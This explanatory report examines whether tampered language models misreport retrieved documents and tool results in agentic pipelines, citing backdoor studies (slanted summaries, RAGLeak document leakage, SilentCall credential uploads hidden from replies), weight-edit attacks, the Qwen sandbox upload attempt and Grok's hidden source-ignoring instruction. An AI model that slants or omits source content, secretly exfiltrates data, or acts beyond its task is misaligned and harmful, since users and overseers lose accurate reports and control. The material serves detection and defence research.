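# Whether compromised models contaminate retrieved and tool-sourced data in agentic pipelines

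## What does it mean for a compromised model to contaminate data?

An agentic pipeline is a chain of software in which a language model looks things up and reports what it found to a person or to the next program in the chain. The model may search the web, query a database or run another program, but the recipient often sees only its report. If someone has tampered with the model, the report can differ from the source material even though nobody has altered that material, and we call this difference contamination here.

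A model is compromised if someone has altered its weights (the numbers it learned in training), its adapter (extra weights that adjust a larger model) or its hidden instructions for a purpose the user doesn't know about. Ordinary models also misreport their sources, but by accident, and the resulting text can be identical to a compromised model's.

Suppose a doctor asks an AI assistant for a patient's latest potassium. The assistant queries a laboratory tool, which returns 6.1 mmol/L from that morning's sample, a flag marking the value as high, and a note to stop spironolactone, a drug that can raise potassium. *Treatment of Acute Hyperkalaemia in Adults*, a UK Kidney Association guideline (Alfonzo, Harrison and colleagues, 2026), classes 6.0 to 6.4 as moderate hyperkalaemia (too much potassium in the blood) and 6.5 or above as severe, with a risk of cardiac arrest. It recommends stopping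 drugs of spironolactone's type at 6.0 or above in patients without heart failure, so the laboratory's note is routine advice.

### From request to report

The model in such a system does not access the laboratory's database directly. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers, explains that the model emits a structured request, then either the developer's code or Anthropic's servers run the operation and return the result to the conversation. OpenAI's *Function calling* breaks the same exchange into five steps. The application sends the model the user's question and a list of tools it may call. The model responds with a tool call. The application runs the tool, then sends the output back to the model, which writes its final response or requests another call.

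For the doctor's question, the tool call names the laboratory tool, the patient and the test. The tool's output is the payload, which consists of the value 6.1, the high flag and the note. The report is what the model then writes for the doctor.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) expresses this in notation. The model M builds a call c, and the tool τ returns a payload z. M then produces its response y from the user's question q, the system prompt s (the standing instructions an application gives its model), c, and z.

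z = τ(c)

y = M(q, s, c, z)

Altered weights or an altered adapter change the model M, and hidden instructions change s, but none of these changes the payload z. The application or the provider handles the payload before the model does, so a copy can exist outside the model's reach. A later check is possible only if someone kept that copy.

Larger systems chain several of these exchanges together, so that one agent's y becomes part of the next agent's z. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines research assistants in which searcher agents condense web pages, researcher agents write notes from the condensed text, and an orchestrator, which directs the other agents, assembles the final report.

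### Fidelity and truth

Fidelity is agreement between y and z. We can judge it by comparing the two texts, without knowing the patient's real potassium. Our working test is entailment. A passage entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the passage is true. The payload entails "the potassium is above 6", even though it does not contain those words, but it does not entail "the patient has kidney disease", however likely that may be. A grounding check is any test of whether the material a model received supports the claims in its report, and a verifier is the program or model that runs the check. Measures of citation quality use the same comparison.

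Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, made the idea testable by asking human raters whether an ordinary reader would accept the sentence with "according to this passage" in front of it. The passage doesn't have to state the claim outright. For example, a passage that gives George Harrison's birth in February 1943 and the release of his first solo album in November 1968 supports the sentence that he was 25 when it came out. Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source, including whether the passage is correct, to other measures.

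The distinction between fidelity and truth owes much to research on summarisation. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes summaries that misstate what an article contains from summaries that add something the article lacks, and notes that an addition may be true. One model correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016 although the article never gave the year. In the paper's human evaluation, however, over 90% of the additions were wrong. An answer can even contradict its source and be true. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a text that dates Google's founding to 2001 and a model that answers 1998, which is correct but unfaithful to the text.

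A model's potassium report can be faithful to the payload without being true, and the reverse can also happen. Blood that waits too long on its way to the laboratory can produce a falsely high reading, which Alfonzo and colleagues discuss as pseudo-hyperkalaemia. Suppose the payload contains a reading of 6.1 but the patient's real level is 5.1. A verifier should still pass a report of 6.1 and fail a report of 5.1, because nothing in the payload indicated a delay and the model got the right number by accident. Similarly, a perfectly copied instruction to stop spironolactone might be poor advice for a heart-failure patient, because the guideline's advice for such patients on this type of drug is to start a potassium-binding medicine when potassium is above 6.0.

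Not all researchers distinguish "faithfulness" from "factuality". *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) uses "faithfulness" for consistency with the source and "factuality" for agreement with the world, but notes that some researchers treat the source as the standard of fact, which makes the two terms equivalent.

If the laboratory tool returns a garbled string instead of a number, the faithful report is that no readable value came back. Sethi and colleagues count it as fabrication if the model instead supplies a plausible number or presents the garbled string as the result. The string matches the payload exactly, but it does not entail any potassium value. They use a separate label, unfaithful refusal, for a model that withholds the value and cites a nonexistent policy or permission problem.

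Fidelity also doesn't cover the call, c, which the model writes. A model that wrongly requests last month's sample and receives 4.4 can report 4.4 faithfully, even though the payload is the wrong one. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), which includes a taxonomy of research agents' errors, lists this separately as argument corruption, a tool call with the right structure and a wrong value inside it.

### Where an error can enter

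A wrong number shown to a doctor may come from the source or tool, from the path that carried the data, or from the model that reported it.

The slow courier is an error at the source, but tools also introduce errors, even when they work. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) describes a research assistant for a historical archive whose date search fetched at most 20 documents. The archive held 4,772 matches for 1920, but the tool's output began "Found 20 document(s)". An agent or verifier reading that line had no way to discover the other 4,752. Across ten cases of this kind, three verifier models accepted a false total all 30 times. When the tool's wording disclosed the real total, they rejected the false one all 30 times. The fault lay in the code that turned the tool's result into text, so z was misleading before any model saw it.

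An attacker can also tamper with the retriever, the component that picks which documents an agent reads. In selected examples from *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), which covers this kind of attack, an agent that had answered a trivia question correctly found no valid answer when a particular word was added to the question. The attack did not require changing the model that writes the answer.

Data can be changed in transit between the tool and the reader. Some applications reach their model through a relay, a third-party service that passes requests and answers between the application and the model provider and can read and change both. If the relay changes a laboratory result from 6.1 to 5.1 before it reaches the model, an untampered model will accurately report the 5.1 it received. The relay could instead change the model's answer to 5.1 on the way back, or a compromised model could report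 5.1 itself. The doctor sees 5.1 in all three cases. A verifier that has the laboratory's own copy of the result will detect the mismatch but can't tell which of the three caused it. A verifier that has only the copy the relay passed on will miss a change made before the result reached the model.

### Backdoors and triggers

Tampering with the reporting model can be as crude as adding a hidden instruction that applies to every request. A backdoor is more selective. It is a hidden behaviour, trained or edited into a model, that stays dormant until the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *backdoor poisoning attack* as one that makes a model perform a behaviour of the adversary's choosing when an input follows a particular pattern. It calls the trigger a *backdoor pattern*, which is a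 change or insertion such as a square of white pixels in a photograph.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) has a plain example in text. A small model learns to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. Users who say they think the capital of Peru is Quito still get Lima. In the backdoored version, a short phrase in front of the question makes the model agree with the user instead. A working backdoor of this sort fires on nearly every prompt that contains the phrase, while accuracy on other prompts stays where it was, at about 88% for the models in that paper. Someone who tests the model without knowing the phrase would see nothing odd. (The paper calls the misbehaviour the "payload", as security writers tend to. That has nothing to do with the tool payload z.)

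*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) separates triggers that depend on particular words from triggers that depend on the meaning of the input. For agents, *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents* (2024) distinguishes a trigger in the user's query from a trigger in what the agent's environment returns, which for the doctor would be something in the laboratory record. The same paper describes a backdoored agent that follows the attacker's route through its intermediate steps but still arrives at the correct answer, so comparing y with z would reveal nothing wrong.

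### Five distortions of one result

The report can misrepresent the potassium result in at least five ways. Each row below uses the same payload, a result of 6.1 mmol/L from this morning, flagged high, with a note to stop spironolactone.

| Kind of report | What the doctor reads | Relation to the payload |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Potassium this morning was 6.1, flagged high. The laboratory advises stopping spironolactone. | Agrees |
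| Fabrication | Potassium this morning was 6.1, flagged high, but a repeat sample was normal. The laboratory advises stopping spironolactone. | The payload contains no repeat sample |
| Alteration | Potassium this morning was 5.1, flagged high. The laboratory advises stopping spironolactone. | One digit differs |
| Omission | Potassium this morning was 6.1, flagged high. | The note is missing |
| Misattribution | Potassium at the last admission was 6.1, flagged high. The laboratory advises stopping spironolactone. | Real value, wrong sample |
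| Slant | Potassium this morning was 6.1, only a touch high. The laboratory has added its usual line about stopping spironolactone. | Same facts, with the urgency played down |

The altered digit is the easiest of these to catch. Missing it is perhaps the most dangerous, because 5.1 is below 5.5, the level at which Alfonzo and colleagues' definition of hyperkalaemia begins. Misattribution is harder to catch because a verifier that only searches the payload for "6.1" will find it. The verifier must also check which sample the number belongs to. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of papers written by AI research agents, similarly distinguishes numbers that no experiment produced from real numbers reported for the wrong experiment, metric or run. It treats them as failures with different causes and remedies.

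A claim-by-claim check cannot detect omission, because the payload entails every claim left in the report. For research agents, *Time to REFLECT* defines omission as relevant evidence that was available in the collected sources but did not make it into the final answer. To find it, a verifier has to start from z, look for what is missing from y, and judge whether it matters. A missing sample-tube number is harmless, but the missing note could leave the patient on the drug.

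Slant is the least well defined of the five. The figures and the instruction are still there, but a busy reader comes away thinking it can wait. Whether "a touch high" contradicts the payload is debatable, since the payload contains only a flag. A reader could object that the guideline classes 6.1 as moderate hyperkalaemia and ends the mild range at 5.9, but the guideline was not part of z. Attackers can use this kind of distortion. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* notes that, as language models moved from classifying text to generating it, the behaviours hidden in them came to include writing text that conveys a chosen sentiment.

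The five categories overlap. If a report changed "stop spironolactone" to "consider reviewing spironolactone", one rater might call it an alteration and another a slant. A model that nobody had tampered with could also produce any of the examples in the table by mistake.

### What stays intact and what lasts

None of these reports changes the laboratory's database, where a doctor can still see the entry of 6.1 with its flag and note. Anthropic points out that a model can describe actions such as writing a file or updating a record, but only a tool can perform them. If nobody saves a distorted reply or passes it on, it does harm through the doctor's decisions but does not spread into the data.

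The error lasts when something stores it or builds on it. Suppose the assistant also has a tool for adding to the patient's notes and files "potassium 5.1" there, or saves the figure to a memory that it consults in later sessions. A week later, a second agent drafts the discharge letter from the notes. Its payload is the first agent's report (z₂ = y₁ in the notation above), and it copies 5.1 into the letter exactly. A verifier that compares the letter with the notes will find no discrepancy.

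Hirsch and colleagues compare passing information between agents to a game of telephone. They judge each agent only against its own inputs, which they assume are faithful. By that standard the letter-writing agent made no error, which seems fair. But the letter is still wrong, and a reader can find that out only by checking it against the laboratory's own entry, not just the notes.

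## Can a compromised model misreport its sources and still look accurate?

In *Spinning Language Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) trained news summarisers to write ordinary summaries unless an article mentioned a chosen name, in which case the summaries were flattering. They called this "model spinning". The tampered summarisers scored almost as well as the originals on the usual accuracy measures. This is probably still the most direct published test of a compromised model that misreports a document it is given.

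### Slanted summaries with normal scores

The main experiment used BART-base, a language model with 140 million parameters, and XSum, a collection of BBC articles with human-written summaries. For each test article, the researchers ran the tampered model on the original text and on a copy with the chosen name inserted. They also ran the untampered model on the copy. A separate sentiment classifier then labeled each summary as positive or negative. They measured accuracy with ROUGE-1, which scores a summary from 0 to 100 by the words it shares with a human-written one. They repeated the test on four other collections.

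| Source material | Positive summaries, untampered model | Positive, tampered model, name absent | Positive, tampered model, name present | ROUGE-1, untampered model | ROUGE-1, tampered model, name present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC articles | 41.2% | 40.3% | 65.3% | 41.7 | 40.2 |
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 42.7% | 40.2% | 54.3% | 42.2 | 40.8 |
| Short chat dialogues | 52.3% | 50.7% | 75.8% | 48.0 | 46.5 |
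| US patents | 83.6% | 44.3% | 91.7% | 40.1 | 39.9 |
| Articles from 38 news publishers | 48.9% | 48.4% | 51.3% | 38.6 | 35.0 |

On the BBC articles, the tampered model's share of positive summaries rose by 24 points when the name was present, and its ROUGE-1 fell by only 1.5. When the name was absent, it stayed within a point of the original model on both measures.

The paper's main result is a 20–30% rise in the slant measure, but the results for summaries vary more than that. The smallest gain was 2.5 points, on the articles from 38 publishers, where the attack also reduced accuracy the most. The largest was 38.3 points, for a version of the attack meant to make BBC summaries suggest disaster. Another version raised the share of summaries that a classifier labelled toxic from 31.3% to 48.9%. Across 15 other trigger names, the gain in positive summaries ranged from 8.4 points for "David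 Attenborough" to 29.5 for "Mozilla".

Even in the main experiment, about a third of the summaries of articles containing the name were not positive. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov explain that the effect depended on where the name appeared in the article, and that some news is too grim to summarize both coherently and positively. They also used the same sentiment classifier to train the tampered model and to score its summaries, so part of the gain may reflect the classifier's quirks rather than a change readers would notice. They left tests on human readers to later work.

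The slant also carried over, more weakly, to models built from tampered material. When the researchers trained a fresh summariser on data that included the tampered model's summaries, its share of positive summaries rose by 12.5 points on articles containing the name. For a summariser built on a tampered general-purpose model, the share rose by 6.4 points. A victim might also download a tampered summariser and train it further on clean articles. In this experiment, that training removed most of the slant, but 3.6 points remained.

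### Why the accuracy scores barely moved

A document has many acceptable summaries. Two careful journalists given the same article will choose different facts to lead with and different adjectives, and an editor could reasonably print either version. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's argument is that an attacker can work inside this freedom. Write Y(z) for the set of reports that a reasonable reader would accept for a payload z, and A for the set of reports that serve the attacker. A compromised model can serve the attacker and still look accurate whenever the two sets overlap:

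Y(z) ∩ A ≠ ∅

Earlier backdoors in text models forced a fixed label or string into the output, whatever the input was about. On triggered inputs, the output of such a model always contradicts what an untampered model would have written. A spun summariser instead favours whichever acceptable summaries suit the attacker, so its output need not contradict the article.

A summariser can vary length as well as tone. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) describes a backdoored summariser that, once triggered, writes summaries several times longer than the user requested. The summaries remain fluent and faithful to the source, but the victim pays for the extra text.

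The overlap scores themselves are the other half of the explanation. ROUGE-1 depends only on matching words. If the two texts have a and b words and m of those words match, the score is

ROUGE-1 = 100 × 2m / (a + b)

Suppose the human-written reference for the potassium report is "Potassium this morning was 6.1, flagged high", which has seven words if 6.1 counts as one. A report that changes 6.1 to 5.1 still matches six of the seven and scores 86. This dangerous report scores higher than the faithful sentence "The laboratory found a high potassium of 6.1 today", which matches only three words and scores 38, because its wording is closer to the reference.

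The same thing happened in the experiment with a BBC article about a lion that had escaped from a wildlife park in South Africa's Western Cape. The untampered model's summary scored 47.6, although it wrongly put the park in a "north-eastern province". The summary from the model spun towards disaster scored 50.0, although it said the lion was "wrecking a tourist's life" and the human-written summary mentions no tourist.

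The patent summaries are a larger example. Even without the trigger name, the tampered model's share of positive summaries fell from 83.6% to 44.3%, so the attack had also changed its tone on ordinary patents. ROUGE-1 fell by only 0.7, so anyone monitoring that score alone would have seen almost no change.

Overlap scores detect a model that stops summarising altogether. In some runs, the classifier labelled nearly every triggered output positive, and ROUGE-1 fell almost to zero. The scores miss moderate cases, in which the summary stays on topic but is slanted.

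The experiment shows that slant can pass an overlap score, but not how much of it would pass an entailment test. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov count an output as useful to a propagandist if it is plausible for the topic, even if it is untrue. They point out that ROUGE doesn't measure truthfulness, but they did not check the summaries claim by claim against the articles. A grounding check might well have rejected the detail about the ruined tourist. It would have been less likely to reject the positive version of the same story, which called the animal "a badass lion", because that is a judgment a news article can't confirm or contradict.

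A single slanted summary would not stand out either, because untampered models often change the tone of their sources. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four older models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Llama 3, summarise news interviews and product reviews. The models changed the sentiment of the source in 21.86% of cases. Most of the changes were to or from neutral, and no model turned a negative source into a positive summary more than 2.2% of the time.

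### When only one answer is right

If Y(z) contains only one report, the attacker has no alternative to choose. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov give the example of labelling each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. A tampered model cannot give a label that is both correct and different from the one an untampered model would give. Any distortion is therefore an error that anyone who knows the right answer can see.

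Translation seems to fall between the two. The researchers slanted a German-to-English model and a Russian-to-English one, and the chosen tone became more common by 22.4 and 13.6 points. Accuracy fell much more than it did for summaries. BLEU, the translation counterpart of ROUGE, dropped by 7.3 points for German and 4.5 for Russian, or 15–19% of the original scores. The equivalent loss on the BBC summaries was under 4%. The researchers think this was partly because the texts were short, and changing one word in a short text can change its whole meaning.

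Some attacks produce falsehoods that fall outside the limits of Y(z). Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, studied small models that describe computer code in plain English. When the trigger was present, the backdoored models described a function as one that safely loads training data from disk, even if it did something else, such as reversing a string of text. In some settings, they gave this false description for more than 80% of triggered functions. A programmer who read the code would spot the mismatch at once, but people use such tools partly to avoid reading all the code. As Wang and colleagues point out, a reviewer who trusts a harmless-sounding description may approve a harmful change.

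A compromised model can look accurate for two reasons. The code summarisers looked accurate because their testers never supplied the trigger. The news summarisers kept good scores even on the articles they slanted, which is more serious because a tester who stumbled on the trigger could still see little wrong in the scores.

In the potassium report, the value, the time of the sample and the flag each have one right answer, so a report of 5.1 is wrong however the model phrases it. But the model can choose whether to open with the result or with something reassuring, whether to write "only a touch high", and, if the doctor asked only for the number, perhaps whether to mention the note about spironolactone at all. An application that made the model fill in separate fields for the value, the time, the flag and the exact text of the note would leave a compromised model much less discretion, though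 it could still enter a false value.

### Evidence from newer models

The spinning results are five years old, and the largest summariser in them had 406 million parameters. No one seems to have published a repeat on a current large language model. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov expected bigger models to give the attacker better results, but their one comparison went slightly the other way. The larger version of BART gained 19.8 points in positive summaries, compared with 24.6 for the smaller one, and lost a little more accuracy. Two sizes of one model are too few to settle whether size helps the attacker. Current models can probably produce spun summaries too, because they will write in almost any tone a user requests.

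*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* is the closest recent work on slant. It covers more than 1,000 evaluations of backdoors meant to make a model speak well or badly of a chosen topic. The backdoored models largely kept their scores on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge. It was hard to make them positive about a topic and easier to make them negative. But the models were answering open questions with no document to summarise, so the evaluations didn't test whether they would represent a source faithfully.

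One observation does involve a large model and a supplied text. For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked chatbots to repeat Wikipedia articles word for word. In February 2025, the chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek openly refused to repeat the article on Taiwan. In April, it responded with different text, which described Taiwan as an "inalienable part of China", and gave no sign that it had changed the original.

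Dai and colleagues left silent substitutions out of the refusal rates they calculated, so this example doesn't show how often they happen. They discuss the behaviour as a matter of company policy and Chinese law, and don't suggest that an outsider had tampered with the model. Whether to call such a model compromised depends on how much its users know about that policy. For a user who knows nothing of it, the effect is much the same as tampering. The substitution was easy to catch because the researchers had the original text and had asked for an exact copy. If they had asked for a summary, the same sentence might have passed as a choice of emphasis.

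Several 2026 experiments use models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, far larger than BART but still small by current standards. One of them, *RAGLeak* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model called the generator writes answers from the documents a retriever has picked. The attacker altered only the generator and had no access to the retriever or the document store, so the documents reached the generator intact.

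The attack was designed to steal private documents. When an attacker's question contained the trigger, the generator put the documents it had just received into its answer, in a disguised form that the attacker could turn back into readable text. Chen and colleagues tested three models of about 3 billion parameters on medical dialogues, company emails and computer code. They counted an attempt as successful if the recovered text scored above 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, for overlap with the retrieved documents. Between 58% and 100% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model and the material. The figures for code need some caution, because the untampered models also passed that threshold 40–44% of the time when answering normally, compared with 1% or less on medical dialogues and emails.

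On questions without the trigger, the altered generators were hard to tell from the originals. Their scores for similarity to a reference answer changed by at most 0.03 on each of the three kinds of material. Someone can therefore change a retrieval system's output by altering only the model that writes the answers, and routine quality tests may not reveal it. The experiment did not measure whether a triggered answer could mislead an ordinary user. The triggered output was meant for the attacker to decode, and a user who received it would probably think the system had broken.

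### What agent backdoors were built to do

Most backdoor research on agents is about what the agent does. A backdoored agent, in the words of *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), "does not merely say something wrong — it acts". *Kerkoporta* (2026) similarly distinguishes backdoors that produce free text from those that produce a shell command, a file write or a network request. This focus is understandable because a deleted database does immediate damage and is easy to count, but it means that researchers have rarely compared an agent's report with its payload. In BadAgent, an early demonstration reviewed in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), triggered agents downloaded malicious software or bought a product of the attacker's choosing more than 85% of the time. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) does include wrong answers among its attack goals, alongside deleted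 databases and mistaken purchases.

*Chain-of-Trigger* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that an agent can perform well even when it has been tampered with. Its backdoored shopping agents looked for the most expensive item in a simulated shop only after a series of triggers had appeared in the right order. Four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters took the attacker's chosen steps 97–100% of the time on average, and almost never did so when part of the series was missing.

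The agents also did ordinary shopping tasks. AgentLM-7B scored 0.38 before any new training, 0.56 after training only on clean examples, and 0.68 with the backdoor. A buyer comparing the three on these scores would have picked the backdoored one. But for the two of the four models that had no earlier training for this shop, the backdoored version scored lower than the clean-trained one, though still higher than the original.

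Qiu and colleagues did not examine what the agents told users about the purchases. Their results make it likely that a model of this size could also misreport a document when triggered and behave normally otherwise. But the near-perfect success rates are a poor guide to how well that would work, because the shopping agent had one fixed target. A model that slants its reports has to find a favourable reading of each new document, and the spun summarisers failed to produce a positive summary about a third of the time.

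The agent study closest to a test of fidelity, *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), examines what agents leave out of their replies. It trained agents with 4 and 8 billion parameters that carried out software tasks correctly. Once the system date reached a chosen year, the agents also uploaded the user's login credentials to an outside address in at least 99.6% of 1,000 triggered conversations. When the models always chose their most likely next word, none of their replies mentioned the upload.

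This is omission, as in the potassium example. The hidden call and its result were in the model's context, but its reply described only the work the user had requested. An untampered model given the same call and result mentioned the upload in over 90% of its replies, so the tampering caused the omission. General ability was again a poor indicator of tampering, at least for the larger agent, which matched the original model on average across 18 benchmarks. The smaller agent scored about 6 points below the original.

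Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that an agent's reply is not proof of what it did. Their agents left out their own misconduct, but no one seems to have measured whether a current model can as reliably leave out something a source contained, such as a laboratory's note to stop a drug.

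## Has this been seen in deployed systems?

Some relays have inserted malicious tool calls into the traffic between agents and models, and at least one public chatbot has run with a hidden instruction to ignore certain sources. No public incident seems to show a deployed model with tampered weights misreporting an intact document or tool result. The closest case is DeepSeek's altered copy of the Wikipedia article on Taiwan, which Dai and colleagues discuss as company policy.

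The table lists the main routes by which tampering can reach a pipeline. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights.

| Route | Best public evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Researchers trained models on tampered examples | Demonstration |
| Altered checkpoint or adapter | Researchers studied backdoored versions and ways to detect them | Demonstration |
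| Edited weights | Microsoft researchers implanted a backdoor without retraining the model | Demonstration |
| Behaviour planted by the developer | A Qwen model tried to upload a test string that nobody had asked it to send | Suspicion |
| Changed hidden instructions | xAI acknowledged an instruction that told Grok to ignore some sources | Confirmed |
| Relays | Researchers found relays inserting malicious tool calls | Confirmed for tool calls, not for reports |

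### Demonstrations with altered data and weights

Microsoft has not seen any attacker use Lazarus, a technique it published in November 2026 that plants a backdoor in a model without any training. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that the researchers had to change fewer than 10 neurons, the small computing units that make up a model. In one example, a change of date could make an agent download and run an attacker's code during a routine task. Until the trigger appeared, the agent behaved normally in standard safety evaluations.

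An attacker would need write access to the stored weights. A stolen account or a breached storage system could provide that access, so companies that train their own models are exposed as well as those that download them. When Microsoft's researchers asked AI agents to inspect the weights, the agents could spot suspicious edits, but they needed a copy of the original weights to detect edits reliably.

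Lazarus makes the model output a command that the attacker chose in advance. As with the backdoored shopping agents, the target is fixed, which is easier to achieve than a new distortion for every document. The demonstration therefore shows that someone could tamper with a working model discreetly and with few resources, but not that the tampered model could misreport whatever data it received.

Microsoft's other November publication, *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), is about post-training, the later stage that turns a general text predictor into an assistant or agent. It discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) presents a two-stage method for detecting backdoors before deployment in LoRA (low-rank adaptation) models, a common type of adapter.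 Microsoft and CrowdStrike both sell security products, so they have a commercial interest in the threat. Demonstrating an attack also shows only that it is possible.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's older experiment, in which slant passed from one summariser to another through training data, is still more informative about misreporting.

The lack of known incidents is weak reassurance. An agent that downloads malicious code leaves a connection in a network log, and the machine may start behaving oddly. A model that changes a potassium level from 6.1 to 5.1 in a report leaves no such trace. To detect the change, someone would have to keep the retrieved data, compare it with the report, and suspect tampering rather than an ordinary mistake.

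### The Qwen upload attempt

The most widely discussed suspicion about a deployed model began on 26 October 2026 with Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells its own AI models, had been testing Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, from the Chinese company Alibaba, in a sandbox cut off from the outside world. Anyone can download and run the Alibaba model.

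In *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, Constantin (2026) reports that the model was asked to write a rule that detects malicious downloads, but instead listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer tools the machine had, and read the network settings. Just after writing in its reasoning that it would not use any tools, it tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba storage address in Beijing. The sandbox blocked the upload.

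Cohere saw the behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000, and a fresh run of the same task produced a correct rule. To look for a cause, its researchers gave the model the beginning of its own command and sampled hundreds of completions. When they added an option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share naming a host on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%.

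Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) points out that such a jump shows how strongly the set-up can steer the model. Critics likewise objected that if a researcher writes the first half of a network command, the model will tend to supply a network address, so the result doesn't show how often it would have started the command by itself. Cohere replied that the original attempt happened without such help.

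KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), a German account, lists further objections. Cohere had published only one record of the incident, which ended before the result of the upload. Nobody had run the same test on other companies' models. The news site VentureBeat looked for the storage address and found nothing there, although the address might have existed at the time of the incident. Cohere also stands to gain if governments distrust free Chinese models. Franzen (2026), in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'*, reports that developers raised this conflict of interest within hours.

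Cohere offered two explanations, a leftover from training or a deliberate design, and said it couldn't tell which was right. If Alibaba trained the model in sandboxes that used its own cloud storage, the model could have learned to put files there and might occasionally still do so when run elsewhere. According to Bot Mutiny, researchers whom TechCrunch consulted thought a training leftover was more likely. One early sceptic who read the released records found strong evidence that the model can invent suspicious web addresses, but none that Alibaba had planted a backdoor. Alibaba had not answered questions from the press when KIberblick published its account.

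### What 64 replays could settle

Three days after Cohere's announcement, *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), from the security company Check Point, described an attempt to test the backdoor theory by replaying the incident 64 times. An outside analysis, Wes's *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (2026), explains that Check Point gave the model the recorded command, cut off just before the destination, and let the model complete it. The 64 completions contained 52 distinct host names, some of them invalid or apparently on the local machine.

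This is evidence against the simplest kind of backdoor. A model built to send data to one server should have named that server repeatedly, because the replay contained the same text that had preceded the original attempt. An attacker would gain little from a model that tries to upload data to 52 different places, several of which don't exist.

Starting from an earlier point in the record, Check Point also swapped the order of two download tools in a check of what the machine had installed. This changed how often the model went on to write a network command. Either a planted behaviour or an unintended habit from training could in principle be that sensitive to wording.

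Wes's main objection is that both experiments start too late. By then the model has already begun a tool call, so the replays can't show how often a fresh request for a detection rule leads to an upload. Answering that would take a great many fresh runs. Suppose the true rate were exactly one in 100,000. Researchers would need about 300,000 calls for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour even once:

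1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^300,000 ≈ 0.95

Cohere's rate covers its evaluation runs in general, so the number for this one task could be quite different.

Even if we knew the exact rate, we would not know why the behaviour occurs. Comparing weights with an original copy, as Microsoft recommends for edits like Lazarus, can expose a change made after release. This comparison would not help if the behaviour came from Alibaba's own training, because outsiders have no earlier, clean version to compare. Wes concludes that the evidence supports calling this an attempted unsafe action but not a proven backdoor, which seems right.

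The incident is only limited evidence about fidelity, because the accounts describe an action nobody requested, not a distorted document or tool result. Two details are still relevant. The model's stated plan to use no tools did not match what it did next. KIberblick, citing The Register, adds that the model's reasoning referred to an earlier conversation that never took place. This is a fabrication about the model's own input, and it can be explained without an attacker.

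### A hidden instruction in Grok

Someone can change a model's instructions without access to its weights, and Elon Musk's company xAI has acknowledged a case involving its chatbot, Grok. In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's system prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, then xAI's head of engineering, responded publicly that an employee had changed the prompt without approval and that the company had reversed the change. The attribution to an employee rests on xAI's own statement.

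The instruction did not change the web pages. Grok fits the definition of a compromised model used here because an ordinary user would not have known that it had been instructed to discard some of what it found. Any distortion would likely come from leaving information out. If a search returned five articles and three made the claim Grok was instructed to exclude, an accurate answer based on the other two would still pass a claim-by-claim grounding check.

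We can't tell from the instruction's existence how many answers it changed, or by how much. It became known because users could read it, but a backdoor in the weights has no such text for them to find.

### What 20 relays delivered

Relays can also add instructions, and their customers usually can't see what reaches the model. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sent identical requests through 20 relays and to the official services for two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. For one question, the official service counted 36 input tokens (the word fragments a model reads), while three relays reported about 4,416.

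The difference could come from a hidden system prompt several pages long or from inflated counting, and the researchers could not tell which. One of the three relays also billed for the extra tokens. Another reported a surplus of about 59,500 tokens, which may be fairly innocent, because the service appears to wrap each request in instructions meant for a coding program.

The study's main test compared accuracy. For each model, Wu and colleagues chose 25 questions that the official version could answer and that cheaper models tended to get wrong, and they asked each question five times. They then calculated

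difference = official share correct − relay's share correct

and flagged a relay's version of a model if a statistical test suggested that the difference was not just chance. One low-price relay got 70.4% of the Claude Opus 5 questions right, against 99.2% for the official service, a difference of 28.8 points. Seven of the ten low-price relays had at least one flag, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. With so few relays, that gap could still be chance (p = 0.07).

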